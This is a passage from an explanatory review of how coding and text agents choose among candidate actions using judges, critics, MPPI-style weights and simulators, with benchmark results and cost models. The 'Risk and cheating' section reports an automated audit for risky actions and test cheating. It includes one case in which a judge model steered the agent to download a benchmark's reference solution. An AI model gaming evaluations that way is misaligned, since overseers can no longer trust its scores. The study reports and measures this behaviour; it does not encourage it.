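Bhandari's team classified every candidate command and compared the judges' picks with a random choice from the same lists. The judges were more likely than chance to choose commands that edited a file, tested the latest edit or ran a check, and less likely to choose commands that only read or inspected files. They usually rejected malformed tool calls. They also preferred longer responses that chained several commands, so each turn did more and the total work fell less than the number of turns did.

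In one task, the agent had to write a C program that behaved exactly like a given compiled program. All four reactive attempts with K2-Horizon failed without writing the required file. One was still probing the compiled program when it ran out of context at turn 170. At turn 47 of an attempt with eight candidates, seven candidates proposed more analysis or preparation, and the eighth drafted the program. Kimi picked the draft, and the agent corrected it over the following turns and passed.

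The same preference can be harmful. Another task required a report on conflicts between three data sources, with the keys source_a, source_b and source_c. Six of the eight candidates used these keys, but five of the six wrote the script without running it. Kimi chose a candidate that ran its script immediately but used the keys a, b and c. The script crashed, and the agent fixed the crash but not the keys. It then checked the report against the same wrong keys, and Kimi approved the submission. The reactive agent passed this task in all four attempts.

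The two proposers also improved in different ways. With eight candidates, the share of Qwen's attempts that ended in a wrong answer fell from 44.9 to 34.6 per cent. K2-Horizon submitted wrong answers about as often as before. With four candidates it gained 4.6 points, of which 3.1 came from fewer attempts running out of context and 1.2 from fewer "agent errors", which are failures of the test equipment, such as a sandbox that stopped responding. Shorter runs may give the equipment less time to fail, but such gains are little evidence that the judge can recognise a correct solution.

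### Risk and cheating

A judge that rewards visible progress might favour dangerous shortcuts. Bhandari told the judge to look for "correct, genuine progress" and to reject repeated failures and premature submissions. The prompt did not mention commands that delete data or that the agent can't undo.

To look for such behaviour, the researchers took 36 tasks on which K2-Horizon had failed at least once without a judge. DeepSeek then checked 360 attempts for 28 kinds of bad behaviour, including risky actions without explicit approval. These are the results for risk and for two of the habits that changed most:

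| Behaviour | K2-Horizon alone | Change with 4 / 8 candidates | Qwen3.6 alone | Change with 4 / 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky actions | 3% | +1 / +1 points | 10% | −7 / −7 points |
| Repeating a failed action | 24% | −14 / −16 points | 42% | −16 / −18 points |
| Retrying without a diagnosis | 17% | −11 / −11 points | 44% | −22 / −22 points |

None of the changes in risky actions was statistically significant. Each baseline figure comes from 36 attempts, so K2-Horizon's 3 per cent is about one attempt. The fall in repetition is much clearer, although for K2-Horizon the choice of tasks probably exaggerates it. The researchers chose tasks on which its reactive attempts had gone badly, and new attempts at those tasks would tend to go better even without a judge.

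The team also looked for cheating, such as editing the tests or downloading the reference solution. An automated reviewer with access to the task files examined all 2,300 passing attempts and flagged 17. It flagged 0.9 per cent of passing attempts by reactive agents and 0.7 per cent of those by agents with a judge, so cheating does not explain the higher pass rates of agents with a judge. In one flagged attempt, the judge reasoned that the benchmark's source code probably defined the expected answer, then kept choosing commands that downloaded the repository and read the solution.

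### Strong judges and self-judging

Both of Bhandari's judges were better at these tasks than the proposers. In public tests with a different agent program, Kimi solved about 88 per cent of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The paper gives DeepSeek's score as 82 per cent in one place and 90 per cent in another. The gains could come from consulting a stronger model, not from having several candidates. Anyone with access to Kimi could give it the task directly. Kimi wrote 89,000 to 98,000 tokens per attempt as Qwen's judge, while the reactive Qwen agent wrote 50,000 in its entire run.

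*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), an independent study from NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST, separated the two explanations. In its main comparisons, the proposer was TMAX-9B, a small model trained for terminal tasks, and the judge was either the same model or OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The study also compared three ways of judging. A listwise judge sees all the candidates at once and picks one. A pointwise judge scores each candidate separately, as WebDreamer's does. A pairwise judge compares two at a time, and the program picks the candidate with the best record, giving more weight to clear wins.

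On TerminalBench-Lite, another set of terminal tasks, the agents succeeded at these rates:

| Selector | Method | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reactive agent) | none | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| TMAX-9B | Listwise | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B | Pairwise | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B, trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons | Pairwise | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Listwise | 64.6% | 68.0% |

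With the same listwise method and eight candidates, GPT-5.6 Sol added 18 points as the judge, while TMAX-9B added one point by judging its own proposals. The best untrained form of self-judging gained only about a quarter as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. The strength of the judge therefore accounts for most of the gain in this experiment. But GPT-5.6 Sol could choose only from actions that TMAX-9B had written, so the small model was already proposing much better actions than it usually took.

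The self-judging gain of 4.8 points is less certain. The scores correspond to 98 tasks with three runs each, which gives a margin of error of about eight points if the runs are independent. Pointwise judging did only slightly better than listwise, possibly because separate scores need a common scale, which is hard to maintain when one command investigates a failure and another writes the solution. A pairwise judge only has to decide which of two commands is better.

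Pairwise judging takes 28 calls to compare every pair among eight candidates, while listwise judging takes one. Kang and colleagues measured about 126,000 tokens of judging per run for the pairwise method, 7,000 for pointwise and 600 for listwise. Removing the written reasoning from each comparison reduced the 9B agent's token use and made it slightly more successful, but it made the 4B and 27B agents less successful.

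The trained selector in the table learned from 117,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons. On separate tasks, its top choice matched GPT-5.6 Sol's 57.8 per cent of the time, up from 38.5 per cent before training. Another OpenAI model reviewed the remaining disagreements and judged 1,810 of them to be clear errors by the small selector. About two-thirds of these errors involved what a command would do or whether it could run. A good simulator would supply this information, so leaving out simulation can lead to errors even when the selector is well trained.

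Zainullina's experiments show that a selector doesn't need to be a stronger model than the agent if it has learned from results. The critic used a less capable base model than GPT-4o and wasn't trained on any GPT-4o attempts, yet it raised the GPT-4o agent's success rate by about seven points. Unlike an off-the-shelf judge, it had been trained on the outcomes of thousands of similar attempts.

Kang's results also support combining selection at each step with a choice among finished attempts. With TMAX-9B, choosing among three attempts raised success to 55.1 per cent, and using the trained selector to guide each attempt as well raised it to 66.3 per cent. With the 4B model, choosing among three unguided attempts lowered success from 38.8 to 34.7 per cent, perhaps because the model was too weak to identify its better attempts.

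### Comparing candidates only at selected steps

Most turns in a coding task are routine, and several candidate actions for listing a directory, for example, are unlikely to differ in value. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to identify when alternatives are worth generating. The proposer first generates one action, and the critic scores it from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a threshold (0.2 in the tests with DeepSeek-V4-Flash), the program runs the action immediately. Otherwise, the proposer generates two more, the critic scores all three candidates, and the program runs the best one.

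The critic's training data came from 500 successful runs by two strong coding models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At each step, the researchers sampled five alternative actions from weaker and stronger models and removed near-duplicates, measured by word overlap. They replayed the rest in the environment and recorded the results. Given these results, GPT-5.6 wrote a prediction of each action's outcome, an assessment of progress and a score. The critic, a version of Qwen3.5-4B, learned to produce the same text and scores from the history and the action alone. The training set contained 30,000 labelled actions from 6,000 steps.

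This method trains the critic on real outcomes but doesn't need to restore environments while the agent is working. Replays happen only during training, so an unreliable one may produce a bad label but can't damage the user's project. Like a simulator, the critic also learns to predict what each action will do, but it writes a short prediction instead of generating the full next state.

The team tested the system on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified with two proposers that it had not fine-tuned. MiniMax-M2.7 had supplied some of the actions in the training data, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had not. Costs are relative to each reactive agent:

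| Method | MiniMax success | Cost | DeepSeek success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 75.5% | 1.00× | 72.6% | 1.00× |
| Proposer judges candidates at every step | 75.3% | 3.35× | 72.7% | 3.99× |
| Untrained 4B judge at every step | 76.4% | 2.26× | 72.5% | 2.03× |
| Proposer chooses among three attempts | 75.9% | 3.50× | 74.3% | 4.19× |
| Gate and selector, untrained 4B | 76.9% | 1.20× | 73.6% | 1.17× |
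| Gate and selector, trained 4B | 77.2% | 1.09× | 74.3% | 1.13× |

The reactive MiniMax agent already solved nearly twice the share of problems that Zainullina's full system did. The trained critic raised each proposer's success rate by 1.7 points, or eight to nine tasks, and triggered a comparison at fewer than 4 per cent of steps. These gains are small relative to the variation between runs, which the paper reports as ±1.4 points for reactive MiniMax, but the similar result with DeepSeek makes chance a less likely explanation. Training improved success by less than a point over the untrained gate and reduced the number of comparisons by more than half.

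The cost figures make the small critic look cheaper than it is, because Zou and colleagues count its computation as free. The critic is a 4-billion-parameter model that has to run on the history at every step, even when the gate lets the action through. The researchers also chose the threshold for MiniMax using 202 tasks from the same benchmark, which could make MiniMax's result slightly optimistic. They did not retune the threshold for DeepSeek.

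Their cost model shows why comparing candidates at every step is hard to justify. Let $x$ be the cost of the text that the reactive agent reads and $y$ the cost of the text it writes. With $n$ candidates at a share $c$ of the steps, the total is approximately

$$C=(1-z)\left\{x[1+\alpha c(n-1)]+y[1+c(n-1)]+c(x+\beta y)\right\}+C_{\text{gate}}.$$

Here $z$ is the fraction by which the run becomes shorter, $\alpha$ is the cost of rereading stored history as a fraction of the normal price, and $\beta$ is the ratio of the judge's output cost to the proposer's. With $x=4y$, $\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=2$ and three candidates, judging every step breaks even only if the run becomes 66 per cent shorter. The largest reduction Zou's team observed was 19 per cent. If the agent compares candidates at 5 per cent of steps and the gate is free, a 9 per cent reduction is enough to break even. With four candidates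 at every turn and a judge priced the same as the proposer, the total cost would be about twice the original even with the 40 per cent reduction in Bhandari's runs.

Which steps are judged seems to matter, as well as how many. In preliminary tests with five candidates, MiniMax judged its own actions only during certain phases of the work. Judging the closing phase, about 4 per cent of steps, gave 76.6 per cent success, while judging every fifth step gave 75 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run and the gap is eight tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. Judging the closing phase could plausibly work better, though, because nearly finished work is easier to judge.

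Using the critic more often can lower success. On the 202-task subset, the reactive agent solved 68.5 per cent. A simpler version of the trained critic, which scored actions without written criteria, raised this to 72.3 per cent when it intervened at 0.5 per cent of steps. When it chose at every step, success fell to 67.2 per cent. Zou and colleagues suggest the training data may be responsible. The critic learned to compare clearly different actions from several models, but in use it had to separate similar actions from one proposer.

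Asking the proposer for more varied candidates did not solve the problem. Success fell to about 70 per cent when MiniMax was told that a judge would choose among its suggestions and was asked for diverse alternatives. The agent's runs were shorter, and it moved between exploring and fixing at different points than usual. Independent sampling largely preserved its normal way of working.

### Whether the gain shrinks with stronger proposers

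A stronger proposer makes fewer mistakes, so a selector has fewer to prevent. An agent that already succeeds 75 per cent of the time can gain at most 25 percentage points. Percentage points alone can therefore mislead, so the last column below shows the proportional reduction in the reactive agent's failure rate. All the selectors are untrained judges that choose at every step, from eight candidates in Kang's and Bhandari's tests and from three in Zou's.

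| Proposer | Judge | Without judge | With judge | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMAX-4B | Itself | 38.8% | 41.5% | 4% |
| TMAX-9B | Itself | 50.0% | 54.8% | 10% |
| TMAX-27B | Itself | 71.1% | 73.1% | 7% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (550B) | Itself | 50.9% | 56.2% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Itself | 72.6% | 72.7% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Itself | 75.5% | 75.3% | −1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Stronger model | 47.5% | 55.2% | 15% |
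| K2-Horizon-375B | Stronger model | 73.3% | 76.7% | 13% |
| TMAX-9B | Much stronger model | 50.0% | 68.0% | 36% |

The rows come from different benchmarks, and most of the gains are within their margins of error. The gains do not shrink steadily as proposers improve. In Bhandari's tests, the weaker Qwen gained more points than K2-Horizon. But with four candidates instead of eight, the judge removed 17 per cent of K2-Horizon's failures and 10 per cent of Qwen's. Within the TMAX family, the largest model gained the fewest points from judging itself. When each model used a selector trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons, the share of failures removed rose with size, from 8 per cent at 4B to 14 per cent at 9B and 18 per cent at 27B.

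The gap in strength between judge and proposer is a better guide to how much a judge will help than the proposer's strength alone. This puts the strongest models at a disadvantage, since no stronger model can judge their actions. Self-judging raised the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron's score by five points on 89 tasks, while MiniMax and DeepSeek gained nothing from it on 500. In Nguyen's desktop tests, too, the stronger Qwen agent did no better with a judge than without one. The Nemotron results differ from the MiniMax and DeepSeek results in tasks, number of candidates and method of judging, so they don't show which of these made self-judging work for Nemotron.

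Better selection could still improve the results of strong proposers. Choosing perfectly among three finished MiniMax attempts would have solved 82.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, nearly seven percentage points more than a single attempt. When MiniMax itself chose among the attempts, it gained less than half a point.

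## An agent modelled on path integral control

A coding agent's selector runs the candidate it ranks highest and discards the rest. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a form of MPC for robots and vehicles, instead simulates many action sequences and executes a weighted average of them, giving more weight to sequences that score better. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, by Haori Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois, adapts MPPI to agents that act in text. Text actions can't be averaged, so the team had to replace this central step. Their agent did far better than the reactive agent in most of their tests, but little of the improvement came from choosing among several candidates.

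### How MPPI works

Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou (2015), in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling*, tested the algorithm on a simulated race car, a quadrotor and cartpole. The controller keeps a plan, such as a list of steering angles for the next few seconds, and repeats these steps:

1. It adds random noise to the plan to create many different sequences.
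2. It simulates each sequence and adds up its cost. A crash, for example, might cost 1,000 points.
3. It gives each sequence a weight that falls exponentially as the cost rises.
4. It changes the plan by the weighted average of the noise.
5. It executes the first action, keeps the rest of the plan as its next starting point and takes a new measurement.

If sequence $k$ has cost $S_k$ and adds noise $\epsilon_{k,t}$ to the planned action $u_t$, the weights and the update are

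$$w_k=\frac{e^{-S_k/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-S_j/\lambda}},\qquad u_t\leftarrow u_t+\sum_k w_k\,\epsilon_{k,t}.$$

The temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights favour low-cost sequences. Suppose the current plan is to drive a car straight ahead, and three samples turn the wheel by +4, +1 and −5 degrees at costs of 20, 30 and 60. Only the differences in cost matter, so with $\lambda=10$ the samples are weighted in the ratio $e^0:e^{-1}:e^{-4}$, or 1 to 0.37 to 0.02. Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The car turns its wheel by the weighted average of the three angles, about 3.1 degrees, which differs from every sampled angle.

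The controller needs no derivatives because it only has to simulate a sequence and score it, which makes the method attractive for language agents too. But it needs many samples. Two years later, in *Information Theoretic MPC for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Williams, Wagener and colleagues used the method to race a one-fifth-scale rally car around a dirt track, with a neural network predicting the car's motion. Forty times a second, the controller simulated 1,200 sequences of 2.5 seconds each, which took 4.8 million network evaluations per second.

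*Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (Honda, 2025) compares MPPI with random shooting, the simplest sampling planner, which runs the best-scoring sequence it finds. In a test with a vehicle avoiding obstacles, MPPI used its samples much more efficiently.

*Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings* (2025) proves that, with unlimited samples, the MPPI solution approaches the true optimum as the temperature goes to zero. With limited samples, a low temperature puts nearly all the weight on a few sequences, and the average becomes noisy. Lei, Nešić and Pu (2026) derive a bound on this sampling error in *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI*. Quadrupling the number of samples halves the bound, but the bound grows very fast as the temperature falls.

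### Why text actions have no average

Lei and colleagues point out that averaging is safe because the allowed inputs form a convex set, so any weighted average of two allowed inputs is also allowed. Steering angles meet this condition, but text commands do not, because there is no midpoint between two commands that an agent could execute.

Averaging can fail even with numerical actions. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, the average of the two routes leads straight into it. Williams and colleagues warn that their method may be insufficient in such cases, although they saw no such problem when a simulated quadrotor flew through a field of obstacles. Honda explains that random fluctuations tend to tip the weights towards one side as the robot gets closer. Until then, the robot can drive straight ahead and lose little. A text agent has no equivalent of driving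 straight ahead, because it must commit to one command at every step.

### From weights to advice

Lu and colleagues kept the weights but gave the final decision to a language model. Their agent works as follows:

1. The proposer lists up to eight candidate actions.
2. A world model with the same memory design as WorldEvolver predicts the next observation for each candidate.
3. A judge reads all the candidates and predictions together and gives each candidate a cost from 0 to 100. A low cost means that the action should make progress or reveal something useful.
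4. The program converts the costs into weights with the MPPI formula and a temperature of 10.
5. A final controller, which is another language-model prompt, reads the candidates, predictions and weights and returns one action. It may pick any candidate or write a new action.
6. After the real result arrives, another prompt labels the step a success, a failure or neither. It turns successes and failures into short lessons for the proposer and the controller, which later steps retrieve by word overlap.

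If three candidates have costs of 20, 30 and 60, the controller receives the same weights as in the steering example, 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. These weights are advisory, and the prompt labels them "MPPI-inspired evidence" without explaining their scale. In tests with Gemma-4-26B, the controller chose a candidate with the highest weight in 78 to 84 per cent of decisions and one ranked second in 10 to 12 per cent.

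In one ScienceWorld task, the agent had to use the environment's "focus" command on an object before picking it up. A lesson from memory included this requirement, and the agent focused on the object first. The judge then lowered the cost of picking it up from 40 to 10, and the agent completed the task. The reactive agent skipped the focus command and repeatedly declared that it had finished.

Lu and colleagues also prove that the weights are optimal in a specific sense. Among all ways of dividing a total weight of 1 among $N$ candidates with costs $C_k$, the MPPI weights minimise

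$$\sum_k w_k C_k+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w\,\|\,u),$$

where the second term penalises departures from equal weights $u$. This result concerns the weights alone. The controller can ignore them, so the proof doesn't make the executed action optimal.

### The regret bound

A second result limits the regret of a single step, which is how much worse the executed action is than the best possible one. Let $\bar C(a)$ be the cost that a perfect judge would give action $a$, and let $a^\circ$ be the best action, whether or not the proposer listed it. Then

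$$\mathbb{E}[\bar C(a_t)]-\bar C(a^\circ)\le\delta^{\text{sel}}+\Delta^{\text{cov}}+2\epsilon+\lambda\ln N.$$

The selection term, $\delta^{\text{sel}}$, is the expected true cost of the controller's choice minus the weighted average of the candidates' true costs. It is positive when the controller ignores good weights, and negative when it corrects for bad ones or writes a better action of its own.

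The coverage term, $\Delta^{\text{cov}}$, is the difference in cost between the best candidate and the best possible action. If the best candidate costs 20 and the best possible action costs 5, the gap is 15, and no weighting of the candidates can reduce it. Coverage matters in MPPI as well. The analysis by Lei and colleagues includes the probability that a random sample lands close to the optimal sequence. With unlimited samples, a lower temperature makes up for a very small probability, as long as it isn't zero. But if a list of eight text actions doesn't include a good one, changing the temperature can't add one.

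The cost error, $\epsilon$, is the largest error in any candidate's score, whether from a wrong prediction or a wrong judgement. One very inaccurate score therefore determines $\epsilon$ for the whole list. The bound counts $\epsilon$ twice because the judge may underrate the best candidate and overrate a worse one.

The last term, $\lambda\ln N$, allows for the weight given to higher-cost candidates. At a temperature of 10, it is about 11 points on the 100-point scale with three candidates ($10\times\ln 3$) and about 21 with eight.

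These allowances are larger than necessary. Suppose the judge's costs of 20, 30 and 60 are exactly right and no better action exists. The weighted average cost is then 23.2, only 3.2 points above the best candidate, while the bound allows 11. For any three correct costs, the average is at most 4.6 points above the best. For eight, the maximum is 9.7 points, also less than half of what the bound allows. The bound is loose because the proof keeps only the lowest-cost candidate's term in a sum over all candidates.

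An agent that always executes the candidate with the lowest predicted cost has a regret of at most $\Delta^{\text{cov}}+2\epsilon$. This guarantee is better than the one for exponential weights because it has no temperature term, so the bound for exponential weights is no reason to prefer them. That bound is more useful as a list of what can go wrong. The team designed the memory around this list, with separate lessons for the proposer and the controller and past transitions for the world model. Nobody has measured the terms for this agent, because the true costs are unknown. If the judge's scores were off by up to 10 points, the last two terms of the bound for exponential weights would alone allow a regret of 41 points with eight candidates.

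### Results in two text environments

The team ran 134 tasks in ALFWorld and 90 in ScienceWorld with three underlying models. The agents had up to 30 steps per attempt. The last two columns give the share of tasks that an agent completed in at least one of five attempts.

| Model | Environment | Reactive, one attempt | Lu's agent, one attempt | Reactive, five attempts | Lu's agent, five attempts |
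|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | ALFWorld | 20.1% | 65.7% | 24.6% | 84.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | ScienceWorld | 31.1% | 46.7% | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 14.9% | 28.4% | 24.6% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ScienceWorld | 34.4% | 32.2% | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | ALFWorld | 38.8% | 64.9% | 48.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | ScienceWorld | 52.2% | 56.7% | 62.2% | 66.7% |

On a single attempt, all three ALFWorld gains exceed their margins of error, which are 10 to 12 points. The largest was Gemma's, from 27 completed tasks to 88. In ScienceWorld the margins are about 14 points, and only Gemma's gain exceeds its margin. With Qwen, the smallest of the open models, the agent completed 29 ScienceWorld tasks and the reactive agent completed 31. That difference could easily be chance, but it is not evidence that the method helped.

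The reactive agent was a weak baseline in ALFWorld. With Gemma, it completed 23 of the 24 tasks that only involved fetching and placing one object. It completed none of the 93 tasks that also required cleaning, heating or cooling an object or examining it under a lamp, even with five attempts. With such a sharp split between kinds of task, the agent was probably making the same specific mistake each time.

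GPT-5.4-mini's results fit this explanation. On cleaning, cooling and lamp tasks, the reactive agent completed one of 70 and Lu's agent completed 43. On the other three kinds of task, the reactive agent completed 51 of 64 and Lu's agent completed 44. The new method seems to have fixed particular failures more than it improved decisions in general.

### Separating planning from memory

Lu's agent differs from the reactive agent in having several candidates, predictions, a memory and new prompts. The team varied the number of candidates and the memory separately, using Gemma:

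| Version | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 20.1% | 31.1% |
| One candidate, full memory | 60.4% | 43.3% |
| Eight candidates, no memory | 56.7% | 38.9% |
| Eight candidates, lessons for proposer and controller only | 49.3% | 44.4% |
| Eight candidates, world-model memory only | 68.7% | 36.7% |
| Eight candidates, full memory | 65.7% | 46.7% |

With one candidate, the agent has nothing to compare, so the weight is always 1. This version still accounted for 40 of the 46 points gained in ALFWorld and 12 of the 16 in ScienceWorld. Going from one candidate to eight added seven tasks in ALFWorld and three in ScienceWorld, both well within the margins of error. More candidates didn't consistently help. Two or four did worse than one in ScienceWorld, and 16 did worse than eight in both environments on a single attempt.

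Memory added nine points in ALFWorld and eight in ScienceWorld when the agent had eight candidates, though these gains are also within their margins of error. Storing past transitions for the world model helped in ALFWorld and slightly hurt in ScienceWorld, while storing lessons for the proposer and controller did the opposite. Memory carried over from one task to the next, and the success rates with and without it separated only after several tasks, as one would expect if the agent was learning from experience.

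The table does not include a version with one candidate and no memory. If the effects of choosing among candidates and using memory simply add up, that version would complete about 51 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 36 per cent of ScienceWorld tasks. Other factors would then account for roughly 31 of the 46 points gained in ALFWorld, but only four of the 16 gained in ScienceWorld.

The prompts may account for much of this remainder. Lu's team substantially revised the reactive agent's prompt from Zhang's WorldEvolver project. The new prompts include instructions to copy object names exactly as the environment prints them and not to repeat an action that has just failed. The agent also reasons in several stages before it acts, and it receives a prediction even when it has only one candidate. A reactive agent with the revised instructions would have been a fairer baseline.

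On two NVIDIA A40 graphics processors, Lu's agent took 6.72 seconds per step, compared with 0.51 for the reactive agent. With eight candidates, it makes 12 model calls before each action: two to propose, eight to predict, one to score and one to decide. With one candidate it makes five, so an agent could get most of the measured benefit with fewer than half the calls. Using the extra time to retry with the reactive agent would have worked less well in ALFWorld, since five attempts with Gemma completed only 24.6 per cent of the tasks.

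### How much of MPPI remains

Lu and colleagues call their framework "MPPI-inspired", and a comparison with the rally car shows how much they had to change:

| | Rally car | Lu's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per decision | 1,200 action sequences | Up to eight single actions |
| Horizon | 2.5 seconds, or 100 steps | One step |
| Source of candidates | Random noise around the last plan | A language model |
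| Cost | A fixed formula | A language model's score |
| Use of the weights | To average the sequences | As advice in a prompt |
| Kept for the next decision | The rest of the plan | Written lessons and past transitions |
| Time per decision | 0.025 seconds | 6.72 seconds |

Lu's agent shares its basic loop with WebDreamer and with MPC in general. Only the exponential weights are specific to MPPI, and the agent seems to work as well without their gradual scale. At a temperature of 1, costs of 20, 30 and 60 give the first candidate more than 99.99 per cent of the weight, which is effectively the same as selecting the lowest-cost candidate. ALFWorld success was 65.7 per cent at that temperature, the same as at 10.

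At a temperature of 50, the same three candidates would get weights of 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20. ALFWorld success fell to 53.7 per cent, below the 60.4 per cent the agent achieved with a single candidate, while ScienceWorld success barely changed. The controller evidently uses the weights, at least in ALFWorld, and does better there when they clearly favour one candidate. The agent is therefore closer to random shooting than to MPPI, except that a language model supplies better candidates than random noise would.

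Because Lu's agent plans only one step ahead, it also has no unused plan to start from at the next decision. Its memory partly makes up for this, because stored lessons influence which actions the proposer lists, much as the previous plan in MPPI determines where the controller samples new sequences. The closest equivalent to MPPI's averaging is that the agent's controller can write a new action, since both can produce an action that was not among the samples. With Gemma, the controller wrote a new action in only 2 to 6 per cent of its decisions.

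## Agents that decide when to simulate

Lu's agent is programmed to predict the outcome of every candidate at every step. A developer can instead give a language model a simulator as a tool and let the model decide when to call it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), using a simulator that makes no prediction errors. Six of their nine models did worse when they had access to the simulator, and none improved by more than two percentage points. Other researchers train the agent to write predictions as part of its own reasoning instead of using a separate simulator.

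### A perfect simulator as an optional tool

In Qian's experiment, the agent chooses an action at each turn and decides whether to run it in the real environment or in a simulator. If it picks the simulator, the program runs the action in a copy of the environment and adds images of the result to the agent's history. The copy follows the same rules as the original, so any failure must come from how the agent uses the predictions.

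The agents, all vision-language models, worked on four kinds of task. In FrozenLake they cross a grid without falling through the ice, and in Navigation they move through a realistic 3D scene to a target. In PrimitiveSkill they move objects with a robot arm. Sokoban is a puzzle in which they push boxes onto marked squares, and a box pushed into a corner is permanently stuck.

The researchers ran every model in three modes. In one, the prompt doesn't mention the simulator. In another, it explains the simulator and leaves its use optional, and in the last it tells the agent to simulate before every real action. These are the success rates over all four tasks:

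| Model | No simulator | Optional | Compulsory | Episodes with a call when optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | >99% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
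| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

The published rates correspond to 684 episodes per model and mode, which gives a margin of error of about five points. With the optional simulator, only Llama-4-Maverick's loss of eight points clearly exceeds that margin. The paper's abstract reports losses of up to 5 per cent, which understates Llama-4-Maverick's loss. Each of the other five losses is uncertain on its own, but all six results are in the same direction.

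The two GPT-5 models are the exception, though their gains of one and two points could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 improved from 77 to 89 per cent on FrozenLake and from 6 to 14 per cent on Sokoban, but each had only 64 episodes. On Navigation, which had 300 episodes, it fell from 74 to 71 per cent.

Models that called the simulator more often did not necessarily benefit more. Maverick called it in nearly every episode, and its performance fell the most. The lowest rates of use, under 1 per cent, were in a separate test of questions about images, such as where objects are in relation to each other. The simulator in that test was Wan2.1, a video generator that produces an imagined scene from a text prompt. GPT-5 never called it, and GPT-4o called it for 0.2 per cent of questions. No model's average accuracy changed by more than one percentage point.

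### Why compulsory simulation did so badly

Every model did worse when it had to simulate, and GPT-4o-mini almost never succeeded. Part of the reason may be the limit of 15 turns per episode, because in the published algorithm a simulated action uses up a turn just as a real one does. When simulation was compulsory, GPT-4o-mini averaged 14.4 turns and 12.3 simulator calls, which left about two turns for real actions, compared with nine without the simulator. GPT-5-mini's real turns fell from 7.2 to 3.6.

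Qian and colleagues don't consider the number of steps a main cause of the losses. They are probably right about GPT-5, because its success rate fell by nine points even though it still had about seven real turns. For the weaker models, a fairer test would limit only the real actions.

Episodes with more simulator calls succeeded less often, which the paper attributes to agents that keep simulating instead of settling on a plan. Hard tasks would produce the same pattern, because a stuck agent has more reason to simulate and each call brings it closer to the turn limit.

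### Three kinds of error

The paper puts the share of misused predictions at about 15 per cent. To find the causes, the researchers compared runs of the same task with and without the simulator. They examined 60 cases by hand, drew up categories of success and failure, and had GPT-4o label the rest. GPT-4o's main label matched the human one in 49 of the 60 cases. This check is lenient because the researchers had drawn the categories from the same cases.

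These agents fail in three ways, illustrated here with Sokoban. An agent can simulate the wrong thing, such as a step across empty floor, and then push a box into a corner without simulating that push. It can also misread the result, for example by mistaking a box against the wall for one nearly on its target. Or it can read the result correctly but fail to act on it, simulating the same bad push repeatedly until it runs out of turns.

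On the interactive tasks, a prominent problem was that agents failed to act on simulation results. They repeated actions or kept revising their plans without making progress. On the image questions, the main problem was that vague requests produced ambiguous pictures, which the model then misread.

Agents also tended to simulate only the answer they already favoured. When the question is about an image, this can make a wrong answer look right, because the video generator draws whatever the request describes. Qian and colleagues recommend that the agent propose several hypotheses, simulate each one and choose the one that best fits what it has observed.

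### What a fixed loop decides in advance

That recommendation is close to what an MPC controller does at every step. The engineer who writes the controller decides that it will simulate, which candidates it will compare and how the scores determine the action. WebDreamer's program also fixes these choices. When the agent runs the loop itself, the language model has to make these decisions each time, and a good simulator can't correct a bad decision about how to use it.

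Qian's compulsory mode makes the agent simulate before it acts, but the agent can simulate a single action and ignore the result. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the same models would fail if a program made them score several simulated candidates. Nguyen's desktop tests did use such a fixed loop, with true predictions, and looking two steps ahead helped somewhat, though the tasks and models were different.

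A fixed loop also simulates when there is nothing to decide. A gate like the one in Zou's coding agent avoids these simulations without relying on the proposer to determine when simulation is needed.

Qian's results are also limited to models from 2024 and 2025. The team left out Claude and Gemini because of their cost, ran each task once and trained none of the models to use the simulator. Newer models may use the simulator better. The researchers doubt that prompts alone will teach an agent when to simulate, and propose reinforcement learning that rewards useful and varied simulator calls and penalises repeated ones.

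### Dyna-Think

Two projects from Columbia University and Microsoft Research train the agent itself to simulate. Their names refer to Dyna, a 1991 algorithm by Richard Sutton that improves a policy using both real experience and experience simulated by a learned model.

In *Dyna-Think*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) started from the long reasoning texts of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 685 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to shorten each text to the reasoning behind the chosen action and the predicted effects of that action, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B to imitate the shortened texts.

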